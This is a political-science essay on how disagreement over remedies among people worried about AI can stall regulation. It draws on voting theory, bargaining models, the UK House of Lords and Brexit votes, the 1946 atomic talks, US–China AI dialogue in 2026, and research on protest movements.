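In the first example the order of the votes makes no difference, because the status quo beats every remedy. Order can matter a great deal when majorities go round in a circle. Suppose the groups have these rankings instead:

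- Group A prefers a pause, then the status quo, then licensing.
- Group B prefers licensing, then a pause, then the status quo.
- Group C prefers the status quo, then licensing, then a pause.

A pause beats the status quo with the votes of A and B. Licensing beats a pause with B and C, and the status quo beats licensing with A and C. There is no *Condorcet winner*, an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the result:

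1. A member introduces a bill for a pause. In an immediate vote it would pass.
2. An opponent first moves an amendment that replaces the pause with licensing. B and C vote for it.
3. The amended bill now faces the status quo, and A and C vote it down.

Group C wanted no law and got none, though it voted honestly in both steps. Group B could have prevented this by voting against its own favourite in the second step.

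Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that, in theory, majority voting is usually unstable when policies differ in more than one respect. There is usually no policy that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, and a long enough series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. But if everyone ranks the status quo last, a cycle among the remedies affects only which of them passes.

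### Veto players

A *veto player* is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the idea in his 2002 book *Veto Players*. His main result is that policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players or their preferences are further apart.

Suppose AI rules range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban), the status quo is 2, and everyone prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal.

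1. A veto player whose ideal is 4 accepts anything between 2 and 6, and one whose ideal is 8 accepts anything above 2. If both must consent, the new policy has to lie between 2 and 6.
2. A third veto player with an ideal of 3 accepts only policies between 2 and 4, so the range shrinks. Adding a veto player can never widen it.
3. A fourth whose ideal is 1 accepts only weaker rules than today's. No policy now satisfies everyone, and the status quo stays.

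The three players who want stricter rules never block each other, even though one wants far more than another, because all of them would accept a small step to 3. The player who blocks change wants looser rules. Disagreement over remedies can cause the deadlock only if something prevents the small step. For example, the only bill on offer might be at 9, or the remedies might differ in kind and not fit on one scale.

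A veto also lets a single group block a remedy. In the three-group example, a remedy needed only one other group to accept it, but if every group held a veto, both other groups would have to accept it.

### The House of Lords votes of 2003 and 2007

The British House of Commons votes of 4 February 2003 closely resembled the three-group example. MPs were deciding how to choose the members of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber. The week before, Prime Minister Tony Blair had told them, "Everyone agrees that the status quo should not remain" (Clarke and Purvis, 2010, *House of Lords Reform 1997–2010*). A minister also noted that a large majority of speakers in the January debate wanted a largely or wholly elected chamber. MPs voted yes or no on seven options in turn, without party instructions, and rejected all seven.

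In 2007 they tried again. The table gives the votes for and against the main options in both years:

| Share of members elected | February 2003 | March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 272–289 | 336–224 |
| 80% | 281–284 | 305–267 |
| 60% | 253–316 | 178–392 |
| 50% | Rejected without a count | 155–418 |
| None | 245–323 | 196–375 |

In 2003 MPs held recorded votes on four of the options for reforming the House of Lords. A fully appointed House, the option closest to the existing one, did worst. Britain still kept an unelected House, because none of the alternatives had a majority.

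Tactical voting probably decided the closest result. Under an order recorded in Hansard (2003), MPs could vote on later options whatever they had decided about earlier ones, and the vote on 80% came before the vote on 60%. In BBC News' *The maths of Lords reform* (2003), the game theorist Andrew Lilico described an MP who liked 60% best and 80% second, and who might vote against 80% to give 60% a better chance later, then lose both. Two such MPs would have been enough to change the result, since the 80% option lost 281–284 and would have passed 283–282 if two opponents had supported it.

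*Conservative Members And Lords Reform* (Tyler, 2003) lists the constituencies of four Conservatives who voted for a House of Lords that was 100% elected and for one that was 60% elected, but not for 80%, their own party's policy. Paul Tyler belonged to a rival party, the Liberal Democrats, but the pattern is still odd. Someone who can accept both 60% and 100% has little reason to dislike 80%, so the four more likely voted tactically or by mistake than out of a sincere objection.

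Still, a handful of MPs voting tactically could defeat the 80% option only because those who wanted an elected House had already split over how much of it to elect. Some MPs also sincerely opposed a compromise. Blair, for example, thought a mixture of elected and appointed members would not work.

Before the 2007 votes, ministers proposed a single ballot on which MPs would rank the options, partly to stop the tactics of 2003. According to *Indicative Votes* (Fox and Baston, 2019), they dropped the idea after considerable opposition, and MPs again voted yes or no on each option. This time, however, they voted on 60% before 80%, as Lilico had suggested, and both 80% and 100% passed. This suggests that the order had mattered in 2003, though the 2005 general election had also changed who sat in the Commons.

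The 2007 majorities may have been partly tactical too. Crikey, an Australian news site, attributes some of the larger vote for a fully elected House to opponents of reform, who hoped the government or the Lords would balk at the most extreme option. BBC News reported that Theresa May, then a leading Conservative, also complained of tactical voting that night. According to Downing Street Says (2007), Jack Straw, the minister in charge, replied that votes meant what they meant.

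Straw had offered a half-elected House as the most likely point of agreement. In UK Government's *The House of Lords* (2007), he blamed a century of failed reforms on people who let the best become "the enemy of the good". His compromise got 155 votes, fewer than any other option in the table. A week later the peers voted 361 to 121 for a fully appointed House, as UK Parliament's *House of Lords Reform (option 1)* (2007) records. Although a majority of MPs had backed a specific remedy, no elected House followed, and in 2012 another government withdrew a bill for one after Conservative MPs opposed it.

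### The Brexit votes of 2019

By March 2019 MPs had twice rejected the agreement that Prime Minister Theresa May had negotiated for leaving the European Union. On 27 March they voted on eight alternatives and could approve as many as they liked. They marked all their answers on one ballot paper, so nobody could exploit the order of the votes.

MPs rejected all eight options. According to UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019), a customs union with the EU came closest, losing by 264 to 272. A public vote to confirm any deal got more support but also more opposition, losing by 268 to 295, and leaving with no deal lost by 160 to 400. UK Parliament's *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019) reports that when MPs voted on four options five days later, the customs union lost by 273 to 276 and the public vote by 280 to 292.

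The political theorists List and Spiekermann tried to arrange MPs in a line so that the supporters of each option stood next to one another. This worked for 511 of the 602 MPs who voted in the first round and 550 of 604 in the second. If most MPs agreed about which options were close together, a cycle is a less likely explanation for the deadlock. In both rounds, the MPs in the middle of the line supported both the customs union and Common Market 2.0, a plan for even closer economic ties, but too few MPs on either side of them supported either option for it to pass.

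This looks more like remedy disagreement than the 2003 result does, but List and Spiekermann warn that MPs may have voted tactically or under party pressure. The cabinet also abstained on instructions in the first round. The customs union lost by three votes, so either factor could have caused its defeat. Giuliani argues instead, in *Indicative votes on Brexit*, that most MPs were following their constituents' interests. If so, an MP might have rejected a compromise because of its effect on local voters, even without thinking it worse for the country than no agreement.

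MPs also had to guess what would happen if they voted no. C. J. Tyson pointed out in VoxEU that they were comparing each proposal with further talks and an uncertain future, when they should have been comparing definite outcomes. In his model of their preferences, a very large majority prefers May's deal to leaving with no deal, which was the legal default. Since MPs still rejected the deal three times, Tyson infers that they did not expect to leave without one.

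His model also allows a cycle in which remaining in the EU beats the deal, the deal beats no deal, and no deal beats remaining. In that case no deal, the default, could survive even though most MPs preferred the deal. Whether the cycle existed depends on how a group of Labour MPs ranked the deal against remaining, which their votes did not reveal. The deadlock lasted less than a year. The Conservatives won a majority in that December's general election, and Britain left with a deal in January 2020.

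### Australia's republic referendum

On 6 November 1999, Australians voted on whether to replace the British monarch with a president appointed by a two-thirds majority of the federal parliament. The proposal lost with 45.13% in favour, although polls had found that most Australians wanted a republic in principle.

The split had been visible at a constitutional convention the year before. Delegates supported a republic in principle by 89 to 52, with 11 abstentions, but the proposal for an appointed president passed by only 73 to 57, with 22 abstentions. Some republicans wanted the public to elect the president directly, and several of them campaigned alongside monarchists for a "no" vote.

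This is the closest of the three cases to the voting example, because supporters of either kind of republic could defeat the other kind by voting with the monarchists. But a republican could vote "no" for two reasons. One might sincerely think that a president chosen by politicians was worse than the Queen. Another might prefer the appointed president to the Queen but vote tactically, hoping for a later referendum on direct election. The ballot was secret, so the totals cannot show how many voters had each motive. Australia has not held another referendum on a republic in the more than 25 years since.

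Divisions among republicans may not have decided the result. Australians had approved only 8 of 42 earlier proposals to change their constitution, so many voters may have been wary of change. The republic would have won the national vote if about one "no" voter in eleven had switched, but it also needed majorities in at least four of the six states and did not win any.

### Which ranking fits the AI debate

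People worried about AI sometimes consider a rival proposal worse than doing nothing, but mostly when it is stricter than their own. Belrose and Amodei object to a pause itself, and Sacks objects to a law that would require companies to slow down.

People who want strict remedies more often call weak ones inadequate, and someone who thinks a measure is inadequate can still vote for it as a first step. Krueger, for example, said that regulation was not enough. The company Conjecture went further and opposed responsible scaling policies as too weak. Partial measures have also received public support. For example, Anthropic endorsed California's transparency law, and Scott Alexander supported short pauses.

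If these statements are typical, the rankings look more like this, with three equal groups again:

| Rank | Strict group | Middle group | Mild group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | Licensing | Reporting law |
| 2 | Licensing | Reporting law | Status quo |
| 3 | Reporting law | Status quo | Licensing |
| 4 | Status quo | Pause | Pause |

The pause loses to the status quo by two to one, but licensing beats the status quo by two to one, and the reporting law beats it unanimously. Licensing should win under majority rule because it also beats the reporting law. If the mild group holds a veto, only the reporting law can pass. In both cases, disagreement leads to a weaker measure than the pause but does not prevent action.

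This more hopeful picture depends on the remedies differing mainly in strictness. But licensing and open weights are different kinds of remedy, and supporters of each may sincerely prefer the status quo to the other. The same could be true of export controls and a joint pause.

A supporter of a strict remedy may also oppose a weak law because they expect it to take the strict one's place. Suppose that, compared with the status quo, someone values a pause at 10 and a reporting law at 3, and gives the pause a 40% chance of passing later if nothing passes now. Rejecting the reporting law is then worth 40% × 10 = 4 to them. If passing it would cut the chance of a pause to 5%, accepting it is worth 3 + 5% × (10 − 3) = 3.35, so they should vote against it. If the chance would fall only to 30%, accepting it is worth 5.1, so they should vote for it. Two people who both want a pause and agree on how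 useful a reporting law is can vote differently because they disagree about what Congress would do next.

Public statements are a poor guide to how common each ranking is, because people who reject every compromise may be louder, and a negotiator may call an offer worthless to get a better one. Field, McLean and the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask people to rank several remedies together with the status quo, so their studies don't establish how common each ranking is either.

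A useful survey would include, for each remedy, the question "Would you support this if the only alternative were no new rule?" Respondents would also rank all the options, to reveal cycles, and estimate the chance that a stronger remedy would follow, to separate people who think a weak law harmful from people who are holding out for more. Legislators' answers would matter most because they have the votes, but they would probably have to answer anonymously. The Commons votes show that legislators' real rankings can remain in doubt even when there is a complete public record of how they voted.

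## How bargaining over terms delays an agreement that all sides want

In the three-group voting example, the deadlock ended once everyone ranked the status quo last, because any remedy could then win a vote. Two governments negotiating a treaty, or two party leaders who can each block a bill, can't settle the matter by a vote because both sides have to consent. Each side can hold out for its own terms, even if it would rather accept the other's terms than have no agreement.

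### Waiting for the other side to give in

Economists call this kind of contest a *war of attrition*. Both sides suffer until one of them gives in. *Why are stabilizations delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses the idea to explain why countries with huge deficits or high inflation put off reforms they will eventually have to make. Balancing the budget means somebody pays higher taxes. If workers and business owners each want the other group to pay most of them, both may put up with inflation for years. The reform happens when one group concedes and accepts more than its share of the burden.

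In their model, each group knows how much inflation hurts it but not how much it hurts the other. A group that suffers badly gives in early. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that the other can bear more than it might have hoped, and eventually the one that suffers more concedes. Each group acts rationally throughout, although both would have been better off with the same settlement on the first day. If the settlement divided the taxes equally, neither would gain by waiting, and the reform would happen at once.

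A simpler version gives a formula for the delay. Suppose two legislators can each block an AI law. One wants developers to get a licence before training a model, and the other wants only a test before release. Each values a law on their own terms at H and a law on the other's terms at L, which is lower. Each loses c for every year without a law. They value future years as much as the present one, and neither can predict when the other will concede.

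1. If one legislator waits a short time t, it costs them c × t.
2. If the other concedes at a rate of r a year, the chance of a concession in that time is about r × t. The first legislator would then get H instead of L, so the expected gain from waiting is r × t × (H − L).
3. If the gain were larger than the cost, the first legislator would keep waiting, and if it were smaller they would give in immediately. They are willing to do either only when the two are equal, so r = c/(H − L).
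4. The same is true of the other legislator. Since either can end the contest, a concession comes at a rate of 2r, and the average delay is 1/(2r) = (H − L)/(2c).

With H = 10, L = 6 and c = 1, each legislator concedes at a rate of one quarter a year, and the average delay is two years. There is about an 8% chance that they are still waiting after five years.

| | H | L | c | Average delay | Average loss to each side from waiting |
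|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 6 | 1 | 2 years | 2 |
| Delay costs twice as much | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 year | 2 |
| Terms are closer | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 year | 1 |

The legislators agree sooner if each day of delay does them more harm or if the competing terms are closer together, but only closer terms reduce the total loss from waiting. If each day does twice as much harm, they wait half as long and lose the same amount. In the original example, each legislator has an even chance of getting 10 or 6, which averages 8, and loses 2 by waiting. That leaves 6, the same as either could have had by conceding on the first day.

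How long the legislators wait depends on how much they think they lose from delay. If each of them really loses 4 from a year without a law but thinks the loss is 1, they still wait two years on average and lose 8, which cancels the whole value of the agreement. Convincing them of the true loss would cut the average wait to six months. So a stronger warning about AI can be useful even to people who already want a law, if it makes the law seem more urgent to them. The warning has less effect if most of the harm would fall on other people, because negotiators may count only their own share.

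### Why a lasting agreement can take longer to reach

People usually expect countries to cooperate more easily when they will have to deal with each other for a long time. A country that cheats on a treaty loses the future benefits of cooperation, which are larger if the treaty would have lasted for decades. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that each state has more reason to fight over terms that will last for decades.

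Fearon's model has two phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and each can hold out for the one it prefers. They then carry out the deal in a *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but does better over time if both keep cooperating. A long future makes a deal easier to carry out but harder to reach. Fearon uses evidence from trade and arms control to suggest that this helps explain damaging standoffs between states.

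Suppose that getting its own terms is worth an extra 1 a year to each side for as long as the agreement lasts, and that each side still loses 1 for every year of delay. The formula for the average delay then gives a wait of two years for a four-year agreement, where H − L is 4, and ten years for a twenty-year agreement, where H − L is 20.

A short agreement is harder to enforce, though. If a country could gain 3 by cheating and would then lose cooperation worth 1 a year, it would cheat on an agreement with two years left but not on one with twenty. Negotiators can instead make a long agreement with regular reviews, so that a side that accepts poor terms has a chance to improve them. Reviews won't help much if the first terms give the other side a lasting advantage. For example, a country that gave up its most advanced chips for four years might have too little left to bargain with at the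 review.

Bargaining over terms can delay rules on frontier AI because many people expect the first international agreement to influence who controls the technology for a very long time. Someone who sees a treaty as permanent will examine every clause more suspiciously than someone who sees it as a trial.

### When the model does not apply

The most important assumption is that each side prefers the other's terms to no agreement. A government that thinks the other's terms are worse than the status quo will never accept them. Its behaviour may look the same as hard bargaining, because a government that doesn't want a deal still has reasons to attend the talks and blame the other side.

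Another assumption is that no compromise is available. If both legislators in the original example could agree immediately on a law worth 8 to each of them, they would do better than by waiting. In an earlier article on why states fight wars, Fearon (1995) gives two reasons why they may miss such bargains. States have private information about their strength and determination, and a reason to exaggerate both. They may also be unable to promise credibly that they will keep the bargain. A legislator who offers a compromise might reveal that waiting hurts them, and encourage the other to hold out for more.

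The formula also assumes that the two sides are equally stubborn. If everyone knows that one side will never give in, the other may as well concede straight away, and there is no delay. This is why negotiators put so much effort into looking immovable, but when both succeed, the agreement is delayed.

Finally, both sides have to lose by waiting. A steady loss can reasonably represent some dangers, since a 2% chance each year of a disaster with a loss of 50 is an average loss of 1 a year. But one side may expect to be in a stronger position later. A country that is ahead in AI might expect to extend its lead and get better terms in two years, while its rival expects to catch up. They can't both be right, but if each believes its own forecast, both will be willing to wait.

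### The atomic energy talks of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to recommend how the world should control atomic energy and get rid of atomic weapons. The United States was the only country that had any, and the Soviet Union was secretly working on its own. Officials on both sides warned of the danger of an atomic arms race. Each side then proposed its own plan, within a week of the other.

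Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented the American plan on 14 June. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June by proposing to ban atomic weapons first.

| | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control and inspection | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
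| American bombs | Destroyed after the control system is working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Enforcement | International inspectors, with penalties that no country can veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto kept |

The order of the steps decided which side took the greater risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Compromise is hard because one side has to go first unless both can act in small matching steps.

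On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved little, since the Soviet Union could still use its veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union then moved somewhat closer to the American position, proposing periodic international inspections in 1947 and suggesting in 1948 that the ban and the control system start at the same time. The United States and its allies thought the proposed inspections were far too weak. The two sides had still not agreed when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

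Both governments said they wanted an agreement, but they disagreed about the terms, and the delay led to the arms race that both had warned about. Despite the resemblance, this may not have been a war of attrition, because there is good reason to doubt that either government preferred the other's plan to no plan. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither country was prepared to take the risks that the other required.

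Their behaviour during the talks supports this. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and President Truman told Baruch not to give up the weapon until he was sure that nobody else could make one. Stalin had made the Soviet bomb a top priority in August 1945. Neither government seems to have minded waiting much. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up. Each year of delay brought the Soviet Union closer to a bomb of its own.

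The Soviet concessions of 1947 and 1948 are some evidence of real bargaining, but they stopped well short of what the United States considered necessary, and the dispute over sequence was never the only obstacle. I think the rival view fits better: the two countries had no agreement available that both preferred to carrying on, so more time would not have produced one. -

The later talks on banning nuclear tests are a better example of bargaining over terms. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on each side's territory and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number. Leaving out underground tests, the disputed part, let them agree that summer to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. Both went on testing underground for decades.

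### What the United States and China accepted in 2026

The United States and China agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They had not formally discussed AI risks for two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Their previous session, in May 2024, led to an agreement later that year that people should keep control of nuclear weapons.

Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first session during trade talks in September. Days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans use Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where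 the Chinese use "AI".

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

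The two governments agreed on an incident channel only four months after agreeing to talk. The formula for delay suggests this was quick partly because a warning about a runaway agent helps both countries and the terms hardly favour either. The July attack on Hugging Face may also have made delay look worse, but it can't explain why the talks restarted, because the governments had agreed to them in May.

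The United States and China also both have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with powerful AI. Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* lists uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons among the subjects Bessent suggested. This agreement about hazards is narrower than the 2023 statement, since Trump has said he has no concerns about extinction.

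### Which terms remain open

The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and probably hire technical staff. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert.

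Some of these details could favour one side. American companies run many of the most capable agents, so a low reporting threshold might require the United States to report more often, and each report could reveal something about its models. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but a detailed account of a test can also show a rival what a model can do.

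The military understanding is vaguer still. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not said which operations count as major, how much a person must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear, for example, whether approving a list of a thousand targets in a minute would count as enough involvement. Leaving these terms undefined made it easier to agree but postponed the bargaining over them.

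They also disagree about where to negotiate. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but the arrangements so far are between two countries. This disagreement need not delay an incident channel, but it could matter a great deal for a treaty that limits development, because other countries would want a say in its terms.

### Chips as part of a deal

The largest open question is whether a safety agreement should include chips. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. Triolo worries that tighter controls would antagonise China and make technical talks harder. The American government instead tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's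 foreign and commerce ministries objected.

If both governments wanted a joint limit on AI development and differed only over chips, the war-of-attrition model would fit well. China would hold out for looser export controls, the United States would hold out for a pact that didn't loosen them, and both would face a growing danger in the meantime. But China would have to value the chips on offer. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy with a licence, because it is trying to build its own. A promise to sell more H200s would probably not bring the two sides much closer.

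Neither government has shown much sign of wanting such a limit yet. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump was open to "reasonable" regulation but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and that he repeated his view that whoever wins the AI race wins. Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the Americans expect to keep their lead and the Chinese expect to close it, each may think that delay favors it, as both sides seem to have thought in 1946.

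China's aims are harder to judge. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, complains that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue. A government might keep quiet because it wants a deal and doesn't want to reveal how much it would concede, or because it has no deal in mind. A specific counter-offer, such as a list of the chips China wanted in exchange for letting inspectors into its data centres, would be better evidence of bargaining.

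The two governments scheduled their next AI session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper udn. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Bessent and He lead the talks on both trade and AI, so either country could offer lower tariffs or larger farm purchases in return for a concession on AI. Such trades might allow a compromise that the two sides couldn't reach by negotiating over AI alone. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could also delay an incident channel that both countries want.

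## What public quarrels over remedies do to outside support

Negotiators and legislators usually know what they want from a deal on AI, but most other people have no settled view and may form one by watching those who fear AI argue about what to do. The argument could make them doubt that AI is dangerous. Even if they still believe it is, they could come to distrust the people warning them or dislike the proposed remedies. These reactions are easy to confuse because any of them may lead someone to oppose a law.

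### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the usual remedy for it, which psychologists call *solution aversion*. But even if a carbon tax is a bad idea, for example, that isn't evidence about how warm the planet will get. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) used four studies to test whether people judge a problem separately from its remedy.

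In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. They then read about either government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market approach, such as innovative green technology. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of the Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' beliefs about the temperature rise did not depend on which policy they read about.

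Liberals did something similar when the subject was crime. Campbell and Kay told participants about violent home break-ins and proposed either looser or tighter gun laws. When the remedy was looser laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The experiments were small, with fewer than 200 people in each. If 60 Republicans took part in the climate experiment, half reading each version, the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 percentage points. Campbell and Kay said larger samples would give a clearer picture. The question was also narrower than whether the climate is warming, since a Republican who expected a rise of two degrees counted as disbelieving the statement.

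Larger surveys exist, but they can't show the direction of cause and effect. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) surveyed roughly 1,050 Americans on whether they believed in climate change and supported a particular climate policy. Belief accounted for about 40% of the variation in support among Republicans and 15% among Democrats. The natural explanation is that sceptics see no need for the policy, but Van Boven and colleagues point out that opponents of the policy may have become sceptics because they opposed it.

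Even if solution aversion is as strong as the 2014 figures suggest, a public quarrel may not make it worse. Campbell and Kay showed each participant only one type of remedy. Someone who follows a public argument about AI hears of several, and a conservative who hates the idea of a licensing agency may like export controls. Public belief in the danger might fall further if everyone who feared AI united behind one remedy that half the public couldn't stand. The 2023 extinction statement avoided this problem by naming no remedy.

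### Tests on AI

No published experiment seems to have repeated this design with AI, varying the remedy and then asking people how dangerous they think the technology is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about regulation, asked respondents to rate AI from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", but did so before its experiment began, so the experiment could not have affected their answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses American data from 2023 to relate perceived risk to trust and support for regulation. Like the climate surveys, it does not show which belief came first.

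The nearest evidence comes from Engagious, a firm that tests messages on the public. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a story about AI that was effective with men and women of both ideologies. The story opens with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face attack and then to future catastrophes, and ends with government action. Under the measures it describes, the Department of Energy would test AI systems, companies would have to report incidents and install a kill switch, and the United States would tighten export controls.

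All of these remedies involve the government, so if conservatives reacted to AI regulation as they did to a carbon tax, the story should have failed with them. It didn't, which is some evidence against a strong effect. That evidence is limited, though, because the story's overall success doesn't show whether a different ending would have convinced some listeners more.

How people describe the danger may also affect outside support. The online essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against opening with extinction. If that is right, a campaign that opens with extinction and then calls for a ban might fail because of its opening, and its organisers could easily blame the proposed ban instead.

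### The charges of self-interest in September 2026

Amodei's call for companies to slow down together under outside scrutiny drew accusations about his motives within hours. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He based this on the proposed remedy. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they could slow it by slowing themselves, and that demanding their preferred rules in return would look like blackmail. But he did not deny the danger outright. According to Asianet Newsable, he said the two companies should slow down if their unreleased models really were dangerous.

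Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, argued that competitors were catching up and a slowdown would protect the leading companies. He also suggested that talk of danger was useful "hype & puffery" for companies about to sell shares. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said the labs should not write the rules and nobody they knew should enforce them.

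Karpf also thinks the proposals would benefit Anthropic, but he believes Amodei means what he writes. He complains that Amodei puts business before this concern, since he is not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf expects evaluators who sit at Anthropic's desks and earn a fifth of what its staff do to eventually apply for jobs there. He wants the government to make and enforce the rules, and cites the former regulator Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much tougher.

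| Critic | The danger | Amodei's motives | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Leaves it open | Doubts them | Companies should slow themselves, without special rules |
| Burry | Suspects hype | Doubts them | Protects the leading companies |
| Karpf | Agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely | Sincere, but business comes first | Government should set and enforce the rules |
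| Trump | Says critics raise things that "won't happen" | Blames "negative forces" | Some guardrails, but nothing that lets China overtake |

A legislator could win Karpf's support by writing a tougher law. The same law would probably do nothing to persuade Trump, who doubts the danger, and Sacks might see it as exactly what the companies wanted.

These reactions resemble solution aversion but are poor evidence for it, because the critics' suspicion predated Amodei's essay. Sacks was already a frequent critic of Amodei, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had already accused AI labs of stirring up fear about security to sell cybersecurity products. Critics could apply that suspicion to whatever the labs proposed.

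A quarrel among worried people didn't set it off either. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had just said they agreed with Amodei that AI should advance more slowly, and Gomez's charge of a cartel makes sense only because the leading companies seemed to agree. Gomez has his own interest here, since Cohere competes with them, but companies do look more like a cartel when they agree publicly.

A suspicious motive is a good reason to give a warning less weight. It is not a reason to think the danger smaller than before. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that a company would warn the public 90% of the time if it were. If it were not, the company might still give a false warning 20% of the time when warning hurts its business, and 70% of the time when warning helps. The listener should then respond to a warning as follows:

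- If warning hurts the company, the chance of serious danger rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.
- If warning helps the company, it rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

A self-serving warning is very weak evidence, but it still leaves the listener's estimate of danger slightly above 50%. The estimate should fall only if companies are more likely to give warnings when there is no danger than when there is. Coxon was harder to dismiss than his former employer because he had given up his equity. Sacks's challenge has a similar appeal, because a company that slowed down alone would make its warning more credible by sacrificing something. Amodei's answer is that slowing down alone would also give the lead to someone less careful.

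### What happens to protest groups that split

Research on social movements offers better evidence about division itself. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups, chosen at random from the hundreds that existed between 1800 and 1945. According to a review by Abigail Fuller, 49% of them won most or all of the new advantages they sought, and groups that split into factions were less likely to do so. Frey and colleagues confirmed the finding in 1992.

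The causation could run in either direction, because a losing group has more to argue about. Gamson's cases were also splits inside single organisations. A split among Anthropic's staff over whether to keep training models would resemble them. An argument between Anthropic and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, is different because the two were never one organisation.

For separate groups, alliances matter more. Steedly and Foley (1979) analysed a sample of 53 American protest groups in *The success of protest groups* and found that those with many strong alliances tended to do better than those that fought alone. They also found that groups trying to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. Disagreement over remedies is therefore most likely to do harm when it stops organisations from working together on shared goals.

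Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, drew on the civil rights, feminist and LGBT movements and concluded that disagreement does not have to end in a split. Kretschmer notes Gamson's finding that centralised groups with a clear hierarchy were best at holding together, while flat groups were much more vulnerable. People worried about AI are closer to a flat group, because they have no common leadership that could settle an argument.

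People worried about AI may also lack a common aim. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the climate movement can contain very different groups because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She wondered whether those worried about AI could agree on anything similar. Hollywood writers striking over AI, towns fighting a data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence have little to do with one another. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that most public support for regulating AI does not come from safety researchers' fears.

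PauseAI's American branch deals with this by welcoming people who are worried about AI for any reason, as long as they accept the group's proposals. That gives it a clear demand, but excludes anyone who shares the fear of extinction but thinks a pause would backfire.

### When an extreme group helps a moderate one

Division can also be useful. A *radical flank* is a group within a movement with more extreme aims or methods than the rest. It might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it might discredit the whole movement.

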